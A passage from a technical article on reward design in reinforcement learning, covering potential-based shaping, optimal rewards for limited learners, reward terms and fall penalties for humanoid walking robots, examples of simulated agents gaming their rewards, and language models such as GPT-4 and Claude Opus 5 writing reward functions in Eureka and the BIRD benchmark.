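| Ride straight to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Go forward and back for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The potential-based term adds 5 points to every row, including the one for standing still, so riding to the goal keeps the 9.6-point lead it had without guidance.

Designers can easily forget to set the potential of the final state to 0. Suppose the potential Φ for a walking robot is the number of metres covered so far, and a fall ends the episode. When the robot dives forward 2 metres and falls, its potential should drop to 0, so the last extra reward takes back the 2 points it gained. If the code instead gives the fallen robot a potential of 2, the robot keeps nearly all of those points, and the designer has accidentally rewarded it for diving.

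Klassen's lecture gives the original proof, which uses the value of each action, the return the agent can expect after taking it. The extra term lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order stays the same. This holds whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. Potential-based shaping therefore also meets Skalse and Abate's stricter requirement that a reward rank the imperfect policies that training finds.

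### What the theorem leaves open

The proof works for any Φ, including one that is highest at the wrong end of the track, so it cannot guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how the potential affects algorithms that keep a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the value of each action in each state. Wiewiora proves that adding the potential-based term to the reward has the same effect on such an algorithm as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-values for each state s.

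A potential is therefore a first guess at the Q-values, and a bad guess can make learning much slower. When an agent has to find a goal, Q-values that start too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Wiewiora notes that the search time then grows only polynomially in environments without chance events.

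The ideal potential for each state would be the return that the best policy gets from it. A designer who knew those values would hardly need to train an agent, but may be able to estimate them roughly. Klassen describes an estimate that Ng and colleagues made for an agent that crosses a grid and loses 1 point per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so the agent advances about 0.8 squares per step. They set Φ to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8.

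How much potential-based shaping helps varies. Straka and colleagues report that an earlier Generals.io agent with potential-based shaping won 71.9 per cent of its games against a version without it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to the weights the designer gave them, which makes them easier to tune. For a robot with many reward terms, that may matter more than learning speed.

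Extra terms of any other form lose the guarantee, but they don't always do harm. Ng and colleagues prove that any such term (apart from simple rescaling of the reward) can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Berner and colleagues took that risk with the Dota reward, which they modelled loosely on potential-based shaping, though they write that the guarantees "do not apply here". A hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing it, much as the bicycle kept its points after turning back.

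The Dota reward included one safeguard against easy points. OpenAI subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own reward so that the two teams, which were learning by playing each other, could not find situations in which both gained.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Potential-based shaping assumes that the original reward already defines the right policy. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) begins with animals, for which this assumption seems to be false. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but animals also find food, play and exploration rewarding in themselves.

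Singh and colleagues take a particular learning agent, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which is the performance measure. The optimal reward is

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)],

where h is the history of the agent's whole life as it learns with the reward r, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The definition resembles the one in *RDA*, with the difference that F scores the agent's life from the first step. An agent that learns a good policy late has already lost fitness.

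The fitness function can serve as the reward, with one point for each event that raises fitness. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, points out that the optimal reward can never do worse than this, since the fitness-based reward is one of the candidates. Experiments are needed to find out whether any other candidate does better.

The 2009 experiment used a task called Hungry-Thirsty, which researchers later used to test how well experts write rewards by hand. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one step and adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The corners with food and water change between lives, so the agent has to find them each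 time.

Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It penalises thirst by 0.04 points per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and performance peaked sharply at 0.04. Other reward functions favoured being free of thirst so strongly that the agent drank far more often but ate too little.

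The simplest reward, a positive number for eating and 0 for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was partly because it contained no negative numbers. The agent's Q-values started near 0, so a small negative reward at every hungry step would have made untried actions look better than familiar ones and encouraged the agent to explore.

An agent with unlimited time to learn wouldn't need the thirst penalty. Thirst prevents eating, so the best policy under a reward for eating alone already includes trips to the water, and the learning algorithm would eventually find it. But under that reward, drinking leads to a reward only after the agent has crossed the grid and eaten. With the penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately, so the agent learns its value sooner.

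Singh and colleagues found something similar in a second task, where the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open than when it was closed. The agent therefore practised opening empty boxes, and could already get at the food when it appeared.

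In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) advised engineers that because agents are often limited, their rewards should often differ from the designer's goal. In their main example, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible. The bird plans only a few steps ahead and wanders at random if no worm is within that distance. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current state, which made it search more systematically.

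The extra reward helped greatly when the bird could plan a few steps ahead, in some cases as much as planning two more steps would have. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, and it did not help one that could plan 8 or more steps ahead, which is far enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, and that the benefit of a different reward disappears as the agent's limits are removed.

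In another version, the bird could plan as far as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on the same square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating worms | About 1 |
| Acting at random | 600 |
| With the best reward found | 7,450 |
| Able to track where worms might be, rewarded only for eating | 11,530 |

The bird trained on exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than one that moved at random. Better tracking of the worm would have solved the problem more completely than a better reward did, but it is harder to build.

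### Protecting the best policy or helping the learner

The two lines of work are compatible because they compare different things. Ng and colleagues compare policies, and their theorem guarantees that the best policy stays best, whether or not any learner finds it. Singh and colleagues compare what a particular learner achieves in a limited lifetime. The bird with 8 steps of planning can carry out the best policy for the designer's own reward, so what it achieves matches what the best policy achieves, and a different reward can't improve on that.

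A potential can help a limited agent too. If the agent plans d steps ahead, it adds up only d rewards, and by the same cancellation the extra terms contribute γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀). The γᵈΦ(s_d) term acts as an estimate of the rewards beyond the agent's horizon. A bird that can see the worm but plans only one step ahead could head straight for it if Φ were minus the distance to the worm. No potential based only on the bird's location and hunger could direct it to a worm it can't see, which is why that version needed another kind of reward.

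It makes sense to try a potential first. If the learner still falls short, the team can use other terms and check them against the performance measure. The right weights for those terms depend on the learner, so a team that changes its algorithm or trains for much longer may need to choose them again.

Singh and colleagues could find good weights by trying thousands of combinations on a tiny grid. A humanoid's reward might have a dozen terms, and ten possible weights for each would make a trillion combinations.

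## Writing a reward for a walking robot

No team can train a humanoid a trillion times, so designers have to choose most of the reward weights by reasoning. They can catch many bad choices with simple arithmetic before training starts. A simulated task with only four reward terms is a good place to begin.

### A simulated humanoid with four terms

Gymnasium's *Humanoid* is the documentation page for a benchmark task in Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments. The simulated body has a torso, two arms and two legs, and the agent sets the torque at 17 joints every 0.015 seconds. The goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. In version 5 of the task (Humanoid-v5), with the default weights, the reward for each step is

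reward = 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost.

The robot gets the 5 points for being "healthy", which means only that its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the floor. The episode ends if the torso leaves that range. The forward speed v is in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the 17 torques. The contact cost is 5 × 10⁻⁷ times the squared contact forces on the body, with a cap. If the robot doesn't fall, the episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds.

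The effort penalty is small. Each torque lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so a robot that runs every motor at full torque loses 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² ≈ 0.27 points per step. Walking 0.22 metres per second faster would offset that. The penalty can decide between two gaits of nearly equal speed, but it will hardly discourage a fast and wasteful one.

Ignoring both costs leaves a trade-off between speed and staying up. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, standing still for ever returns 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. A gait at 1 metre per second earns 6.25 per step, and if it ends in a fall after n steps it returns

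6.25 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/(1 − 0.99) = 625 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

This is more than 500 only if 0.99ⁿ is below 0.2, which takes about 160 steps. Faster gaits can afford to fall sooner.

| Speed (m/s) | Steps before a fall to match standing still | Seconds | Metres covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 219 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 160 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 109 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 69 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

A robot that can manage only a step or two before falling earns more by standing still, so the reward encourages it to learn balance first, but it may then never learn to walk. If this happens, the designer can lower the 5 or raise the 1.25. At a given speed, the number of time steps a gait must last to earn more than standing still depends only on the ratio between these two numbers and on γ. With 1 point for being healthy instead of 5, a gait at 1 metre per second would have to last only 59 time steps.

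The discount factor, γ, matters as much as the weights. With γ at 0.97, the 1 metre per second gait must last 53 steps, or 0.8 seconds, to earn as much as standing still. With no discounting over the full 1,000 steps, it must last 800 steps, or 12 seconds. In training at γ = 0.99, the gait scores 614 if it falls after 400 steps, while standing still scores 500. If performance is measured by the undiscounted total reward, the same gait scores 2,500 and standing still scores 5,000.

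The code has not always matched the formula. Gymnasium lists a bug in version 4 that made the contact cost always 0, and another, fixed in version 5, that gave the robot its 5 points even when it was not healthy. A fall normally ends the episode, so the robot got these points for the step in which it fell. Neither bug is likely to change a good gait much, but two teams reporting scores on "Humanoid" may have trained on different rewards.

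MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Humanoid* describes a version of the task with a vector reward, which keeps speed and control cost separate. Weighting them by 1.25 and 0.1 recovers the standard reward.

### Following a commanded velocity

Few people want a robot that always walks as fast as it can. An operator normally sends a command with a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and the robot should match it. Most designers reward this with a bell-shaped curve:

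r = w · exp(−e²/σ²).

Here e is the difference between the commanded and the actual velocity, w is the weight and σ (sigma) sets the tolerance. The reward is w when the velocities match, 37 per cent of w when the error equals σ, and almost zero when the error is large. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, use a σ of 0.5 metres per second for two humanoids and five four-legged robots in simulation. *STEP* (2026), a paper on humanoids that adapt their steps to the terrain they see, uses the same value.

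A robot can earn much of this reward by standing still when the commanded speed is low. A stationary robot's error equals the commanded speed, so it gets exp(−0.36), or about 70 per cent of the maximum, at a command of 0.3 metres per second, compared with exp(−4), or about 2 per cent, at 1 metre per second.

| Tolerance σ | Command 0.3 m/s | Command 0.5 m/s | Command 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 2% | 0% |
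| 0.5 | 70% | 37% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 91% | 78% | 37% |

*Share of the tracking reward that a robot earns by standing still.*

Narrowing the curve to correct this makes fast commands harder to learn. Suppose a motionless robot, commanded to walk at 1 metre per second, starts to creep forward at 0.1 metres per second. Its share of the reward rises from 37 to 44 per cent with σ at 1.0, and from 2 to 4 per cent with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.25 both shares are practically 0, so the robot gets no sign that creeping is an improvement. A σ of 0.5 is a compromise for commands of around 1 metre per second.

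Copying σ from one paper to another is risky because the formulas differ. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, trained a humanoid called the AgiBot X2 to cross stairs and gaps. They list a σ of 0.25 but divide by σ instead of σ², so their curve is the one in the table's middle row. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide by 2σ², which makes the curve wider. With σ at 0.5, standing still under a command of 1 metre per second would earn 14 per cent. A designer who takes the 0.25 from Yu and colleagues and uses it in the formula with σ² cuts the share for standing still at 0.3 metres per second from 70 to 24 per cent, and unknowingly removes the guidance for fast commands.

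A robot is also more likely to stand still when the commanded speed is low. Suppose tracking is the only reward, γ is 0.99 and each time step lasts 0.02 seconds. At a commanded speed of 0.3 metres per second, a perfect walk that ends in a fall must last about 120 time steps (2.4 seconds) to be worth more than standing still, compared with 2 time steps at 1 metre per second. Hard terrain has a similar effect because it makes falls more likely. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot trained with only the exponential tracking reward stopped in front of stepping stones and balance beams and never learned to cross them.

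A common remedy for halting is to reward progress towards a position on the far side. The robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* could not track its position, so its designers added a bonus whenever its forward speed was within a band around the command. *STEP* penalizes turning errors that are larger than both 0.1 and half the commanded turning rate. A robot that ignores a command to turn slowly therefore incurs a penalty, even if it still collects much of the bell-shaped reward.

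Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a third remedy in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design*. They add up the velocity error of their 1.2-metre robot, Duke Humanoid V2, over time and reward the robot for keeping the total small. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.3 metres per second is 1.5 metres behind after 5 seconds, so its reward keeps shrinking. This reward depends on history, and the designers give the running total to the network that estimates returns during training.

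A walking robot sometimes needs to stand still. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) set the commanded velocity to zero 20 per cent of the time because, they explain, the robot would otherwise constantly walk on the spot. Yu and colleagues add a small penalty for moving the joints away from their default positions when the command is close to zero.

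### Posture, feet and motors

A robot can match a commanded velocity while stooping, sliding its feet or shaking its motors, so designers add a reward term for each of these defects. The table gives the weights from three 2026 papers on work with real humanoids: Yu and colleagues (AgiBot X2), Xia and colleagues (Duke Humanoid V2) and Mestres and colleagues (Unitree G1). A dash means the reward has no such term.

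| Term | Defect it removes | AgiBot X2 | Duke V2 | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded linear velocity | Standing still or walking at the wrong speed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1, rising to 3 |
| Upright posture | Leaning or stooping | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Body height | Walking in a crouch | 0.4 | – | 1 |
| Foot air time | Shuffling, or swings that last too long | −2.0 | 0.2 | – |
| Foot slip | Feet that slide while on the ground | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
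| Torque | Straining the motors | −0.6 | −0.002 | – |
| Change in action | Jerky commands to the motors | −0.12 | −0.5 | −0.15 |

The weights mean little without the formulas they multiply. In the torque row, Yu and colleagues' weight of −0.6 is 300 times Xia and colleagues' −0.002, but it produces a much smaller penalty for a motor at its limit. Yu and colleagues divide each torque by the motor's maximum, square it and average over 21 joints, so one motor at its limit subtracts 0.6/21, or about 0.03 points per step. Xia and colleagues square only the torque above half the motor's limit, measured in newton metres. Their robot's knee has a limit of 120 newton metres, so full torque subtracts 0.002 × 60² = 7.2 points, which nearly prohibits running the knee at its limit. Sabatini and colleagues square the whole torque and use a weight of −1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the G1's knees, so 120 newton metres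 would subtract about 0.002 points.

**Posture and height.** The upright term uses the direction of gravity measured by the robot's sensors. If the torso leans, part of gravity points along the robot's horizontal axes, and the reward shrinks. For the AgiBot X2, a lean of about 6 degrees cuts the upright reward to 37 per cent of its maximum. A robot can keep its torso vertical and still walk with deeply bent knees, so the reward also includes a height term. The X2's target height is 0.68 metres, and a torso 10 centimetres too low cuts the height reward to 37 per cent of its maximum.

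When a posture reward is added to a velocity reward, the robot can earn one without the other. This was a problem for Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, who taught the four-legged Unitree Go2 to walk on its hind legs, because it can match any reasonable velocity on all fours. Their height term has the largest weight in the reward, 8, and a target of 0.55 metres, but it decreases slowly as the robot moves away from that height. A robot on all fours with its torso at 0.3 metres would still earn 78 per cent of it, so standing up gains only 1.8 of the 8 points. The rewards for linear velocity, turning rate and joint positions (2 points each) are therefore multiplied by a yes-or-no condition so that they count only while the robot is upright, which makes 6 more points depend on standing up.

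**Feet.** Air-time terms in different papers can have opposite effects. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) rewards each foot for the time it spends in the air, to make a humanoid take distinct steps instead of shuffling. Yu and colleagues' air-time term penalises any swing longer than 0.4 seconds, so a swing of 0.6 seconds loses the robot 0.4 points when the foot lands. They discourage shuffling with a separate term, which gives the robot 0.2 points per step if exactly one foot was on the ground at some moment in the past 0.2 seconds. Their air-time penalty alone would not discourage shuffling, because a foot that stays on the ground has no swing to penalise.

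A robot can also exploit a reward for long swings by balancing on one leg, which keeps the other foot in the air indefinitely. *STEP* counts at most 0.3 seconds of air time, and only while the command is above a small threshold. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) also gives its air-time reward only when the robot has a command to move. It measures either how long one foot has been on the ground or how long the other has been in the air, whichever is shorter.

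The slip term is the squared horizontal speed of each foot while it is touching the ground. At a weight of −0.2, a foot that slides at 0.5 metres per second reduces the reward by 0.05 per step. A separate stumble term penalises a foot for catching on something, such as the front of a stair. Yu and colleagues apply it when the horizontal force on a foot is more than three times the vertical force, and *Touch Dreaming* applies it when the horizontal force is more than five times the vertical. Both use a weight of −2.

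On stairs, a penalty given after the foot lands comes late, because the robot chose where to put the foot during the swing. Yu and colleagues train a model to predict where each swinging foot will land, and reward the robot according to how much of the sole will be supported. If a quarter of one sole will hang over an edge, the reward for that moment falls to 37 per cent of its full value. In simulated trials, removing the prediction or the whole foothold reward reduced the robot's success more than removing any other part of the method.

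The action is usually a target position for each joint, sent 50 times a second. In simulation, where motors don't wear out, a policy can shake these targets rapidly. The standard penalty is the square of the change from one action to the next. It penalizes a joint target that goes 0, 1, 0, 1 as much as one that moves steadily through 0, 1, 2, 3, because both change by 1 at each step. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second penalty. They take the difference between successive changes, a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}, and square it, which gives 4 per step for the shaking target and 0 for the steady one.

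### How many terms a robot needs

A reward doesn't need every term in the table. Seo and colleagues write that designers have traditionally used 20 or more terms for humanoids, which makes tuning difficult and training brittle. Their reward has fewer than ten. It rewards the robot for tracking a target velocity, raising its swinging foot to a target height and not falling, and it penalizes extreme joint positions, crossed or badly turned feet, a tilted torso and abrupt actions. They add a term only if training fails without it.

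This list has no terms for body height, foot air time, foot slip or torque. Yet policies trained with it for 15 minutes on one graphics processor walked over rough ground in simulation while being pushed at random. The same terms worked for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and for three learning algorithms. Some of the missing terms may be unnecessary because other terms partly control the same behavior. For instance, a foot that has to reach a target height during its swing can't shuffle.

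Sabatini and colleagues object that this approach relies on "task-specific reward engineering", which limits its use on new robots. They reused existing rewards unchanged to test whether a different learning algorithm could match the usual one. But those rewards contain choices specific to each robot. The G1's reward has a term for its fingers and a penalty of −0.1 for sliding feet, while the Unitree H1's penalty is −0.25. Sabatini and colleagues also found that the G1 did not always move naturally when it earned a high reward, and they suggest revisiting the reward. Seo and colleagues' list seems the better starting point, since a designer can tell what each term contributes.

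### Falls and survival bonuses

A robot that loses a point at every step on its way to a target can learn to fall over, because falling ends the episode. A walking reward with many penalties can have the same effect. Early in training, a clumsy robot might earn 0.02 points per step for tracking and lose 0.30 for sliding feet, high torques and jerky actions. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, staying up forever would return −28, while an unpenalised fall at the start would return about 0.

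*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted this effect for a simulated pendulum that had to stay near a set position. When the reward consisted only of penalties, ending the episode once the pendulum left the permitted region created a false optimum, in which it left the region and so avoided further penalties. Adding an alive bonus at each step removed the false optimum. The paper warns that earlier work had not emphasised the danger enough, although many benchmarks already used such a bonus.

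Designers still end the episode after a fall. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained animated characters to copy recorded movements, ends it when the torso or head touches the ground, and the character gets no reward for the remaining time. Without this rule, data from early training would consist mostly of characters struggling on the floor, and the network would use much of its capacity on situations where it can learn little about walking.

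The designer can make a fall costly by adding a bonus b for each step on its feet or a single penalty P when it falls. In a task with no time limit, these are two ways of writing the same incentive. If the robot falls at step T, its bonuses add up to

b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ · b/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ, a survival bonus of b per step adds up to b/(1 − γ), a constant the robot can't change, minus a penalty of b/(1 − γ) for falling, discounted according to when the robot falls. With γ at 0.99, the simulated humanoid's 5 points per step are equivalent to a penalty of 500. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a survival bonus with a weight of 1, which would be equivalent to a penalty of 100 at the same γ and 33 with γ at 0.97. Replacing the bonus with the penalty is potential-based shaping with the same potential for every state except a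 fall. The robot may still learn at a different speed, because it receives the bonus from the first step but the penalty only when it falls.

By the same calculation, the penalty P has to be larger than c/(1 − γ) to prevent deliberate falls, where c is the number of points an average step loses. Sabatini and colleagues use a termination weight of −200 for both humanoids. With γ at 0.99, this is enough as long as an average step loses fewer than 2 points.

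A reward may give a robot a large bonus for surviving even if it has no survival term. Xia and colleagues' table has neither an alive term nor a fall penalty, but its tracking and posture terms are worth up to 10.7 points per step. A robot commanded to walk straight ahead could earn 7.7 of them by standing upright with its arms and cameras in the right positions, even if it got nothing for linear velocity. Adding a survival bonus of 5 would make standing still worth 12.7 of 15.7 points and reduce the share that depends on walking from 28 to 19 per cent.

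Penalties can also make a robot delay walking. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewarded a legged robot for being at a target position at the end of the episode and penalized it throughout, more heavily when it walked. Discounting gives later penalties less weight, so the robot did better by waiting before it set off. The designers added a penalty for stalling. They also had to spread the main reward over a period of time, because otherwise the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment.

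The code has to distinguish episodes that end because time ran out from those that end in a fall. Seo and colleagues' episodes last at most 20 seconds. If the learning algorithm assumes that no reward can follow the time limit, it assigns a robot still walking well at 20 seconds a future return of zero, as it would after a fall. Sabatini and colleagues correct this by saving the robot's last observation before the simulator resets it and estimating the return it would have earned from there. A fall penalty should also not apply when time runs out.

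The right weight for a safety penalty is hard to know in advance. Mestres and colleagues tested this with a G1 that had to squat without dropping below 0.4 metres. With the right weight, adding a penalty to a standard algorithm worked about as well as their own method, but they found that this weight depends heavily on the task. Their method replaces the weight with a limit on how often the robot may become unsafe. For walking, "unsafe" meant a torso below 0.67 metres, a lean beyond set angles, or a centre of pressure outside the area between the feet. With their method, the robot became unsafe far less often than with the standard algorithm and eventually earned a similar reward.

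### Weights and the time step

Xia et al. and Mestres et al. both trained their robots with mjlab, an open-source package. By default, mjlab multiplies every reward term by the length of a time step, according to its *Rewards* documentation page. Each weight is therefore in points per second, and a robot that walks for 10 seconds gets the same total at 50 steps per second as at 200. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* also scales its weights this way.

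Scaling rewards by the time step works for anything continuous, such as tracking a velocity, but a fall happens in a single step. With a step of 0.02 seconds, a termination weight of −200 subtracts only 200 × 0.02 = 4 points. In code that scales rewards this way, perfect tracking with Sabatini and colleagues' weights for the G1 earns 3 points per second. A designer who forgot the scaling would think a fall cancels out 67 seconds of perfect tracking, when it cancels out only 1.3 seconds.

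Without scaling, perfect tracking would earn 3 points per step and a fall would subtract 200, which again equals the reward for 67 steps, or 1.3 seconds, of perfect tracking. The balance changes only when someone mixes weights from the two kinds of code or changes the time step. If the controller runs at 200 steps per second, a fall in scaled code subtracts only 1 point, the reward for a third of a second of perfect tracking. Penalties that apply only at the moment a foot lands shrink in the same way. The designer has to enter a weight of −10,000 for a fall to subtract 200 points in scaled code at 50 steps per second.

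The simulated humanoid's formula has no such scaling, so its 5 points per step come to 333 points per second.

### An order of work

These calculations suggest an order for writing the reward.

1. Write the task term first. For a tracking reward, calculate what standing still earns at the slowest and fastest commands, and choose σ accordingly.
2. Add the termination rule and a survival bonus or fall penalty. Check that a clumsy step on its feet is worth more to the robot than a fall, and work out how long a risky gait has to last to beat standing still.
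3. Train the robot and watch it move. Add one regularising term (a penalty on how it moves, such as the one for jerky actions) for a defect that is visible, then train it again before adding another.
4. Start the penalties small. Seo and colleagues raise theirs as the robot learns to stay up for longer. *Hold My Beer* (2025), which trained a humanoid to walk while holding its hand steady, applies a separate scale to all negative terms so that the robot learns the task first and smooth movement later.
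5. Log every term separately from the first run. mjlab does this automatically and divides each sum by the length of the episode, so that short and long episodes are comparable.

The separate logs matter because the total reward can rise while the robot fails at its task. In the following example, the robot is commanded to walk at 0.3 metres per second, σ is 0.5, and tracking and survival each have a weight of 1. The penalties are invented but plausible.

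| Points per step | Standing still | Walking clumsily at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Survival | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change in action | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Torque | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Total | 1.67 | 1.59 |

The robot is standing still, even though its total reward of 1.67 out of a possible 2 suggests that it is nearly finished. The log shows the tracking term stuck at 0.70, which is exactly the value for standing still. Walking would gain 0.29 points for tracking but lose 0.37 in penalties, so the robot earns more by not moving. If the designer halves both penalties, walking earns 1.79 and standing still earns 1.69. The designer can raise the penalties again once the robot walks more smoothly.

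## Gaits that score well without being the walk that was wanted

If you log each reward term separately, you can spot a robot that stands still, because its tracking term stops rising. The log helps less when every term is high and the robot is moving but isn't recognizably walking. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Simulated walkers did it decades before anyone trained a humanoid this way.

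### Falling over as a way to travel

In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks. His program kept the highest-scoring creatures and varied them to make the next generation. On land, the score was a creature's average speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like crawling. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that he got tall, rigid creatures that toppled over, some of them adding a somersault to travel further. When a rigid tower 10 metres tall falls, its middle moves 5 metres sideways, so it averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds without any control. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before he began to measure its speed.

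Sims scored his swimming creatures on the right quantity, but some of them exploited errors in the simulator. It calculated motion in small steps, using a simple method whose errors grew when something moved fast. These creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

Both kinds of failure continued after researchers moved from breeding to reinforcement learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot from 2019 that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It also points out that a better learning algorithm can make such failures more likely, because it finds intricate exploits that a weaker one might miss, settling instead for something close to the intended behaviour.

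### Letting a language model write the reward

A designer who sees a robot sliding on its side normally edits the reward and trains again. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 per cent said the results were suboptimal. Eureka was the first widely used method for handing this loop to a language model:

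1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the agent's observations, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each reward function that runs.
3. It scores each policy with a performance measure that comes with the task.
4. It shows GPT-4 the best reward function, with a record of how each term changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

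Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times, producing up to 400 policies per task. Across 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot, the rewards it found beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, so they did not favour Eureka. When GPT-4 was given only the overall task scores from successive points in training, without the record of separate terms, the average normalised score on the nine tasks, which included the humanoid, fell by 28.6 per cent.

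For the humanoid, the performance measure was forward velocity. On a version of the humanoid with four reward terms, Eureka's reward produced a score of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official one. One of the rewards that GPT-4 wrote along the way, for a similar humanoid, shows how such a measure can favour speed over an upright posture. Its main term was the exponential of forward speed, which gave 2.7 points per step at 1 metre per second and 55 at 4. A second term, meant to keep the robot upright, was the exponential of the torso's height. If the two terms count equally, speeding up from 3 to 3.1 metres per second gains 2.1 points, while dropping the torso from 1.3 metres to 1 metre loses only about 1.

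Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic feedback with a person's comments in everyday language. They showed 20 uninvolved students a video of the resulting gait beside one from the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the gait trained on comments, although it had scored lower on the performance measure. It was a little slower but looked safer and more stable.

Later work has questioned how much of the reward a language model should write. *MAPL* (2026), a paper on legged robots, notes that language models have a limited grasp of numerical reward values, so people still do a lot of tuning. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose the form of each requirement in a formal logic for signals that change over time, but leave the numbers blank. The method then uses recordings of expert behaviour to fill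 in the numbers and remove any requirement that the expert regularly breaks. The team has tested this only in simulation, and somebody has to decide whose behaviour counts as expert.

### Six methods under equal conditions

By 2026 there were more than a dozen methods like Eureka, and their papers used different simulators, language models and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced the BIRD benchmark to compare them fairly. Researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic rebuilt 14 methods in one framework and ran six of them on 21 tasks. Ten tasks involved a robot arm handling objects, five used simple simulated bodies, and four had a robot help a person with care such as feeding. The last two were walking and crawling from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid.

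Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search had five rounds of eight rewards and trained 40 policies, except with the CARD method, which trained only four. Five of the methods (Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R* and CARD) could use scores supplied with the benchmark. The sixth, RDA, had no access to those scores and instead used a model that can read images to rate, from video frames, how fully a policy had completed the task.

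REvolve, which develops several groups of rewards side by side instead of refining a single winner, did best everywhere except on the humanoid tasks, where RDA beat it. None of the others was consistently better than the rest. The team also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
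- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using success at the task as the score
- letting the model see the last four turns of its own work.

Showing the model the simulator's source code or giving it tips on reward design had no clear benefit. But these tests covered six robot-arm tasks and three simple bodies, none of them humanoid, so they are weak evidence about what helps a robot learn to walk.

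Starting from RDA, the team tried 24 combinations of choices and arrived at a method called ERA-U, which ranks rewards by the image model's rating. A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks them by the reference reward, the hand-written one distributed with each task. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second.

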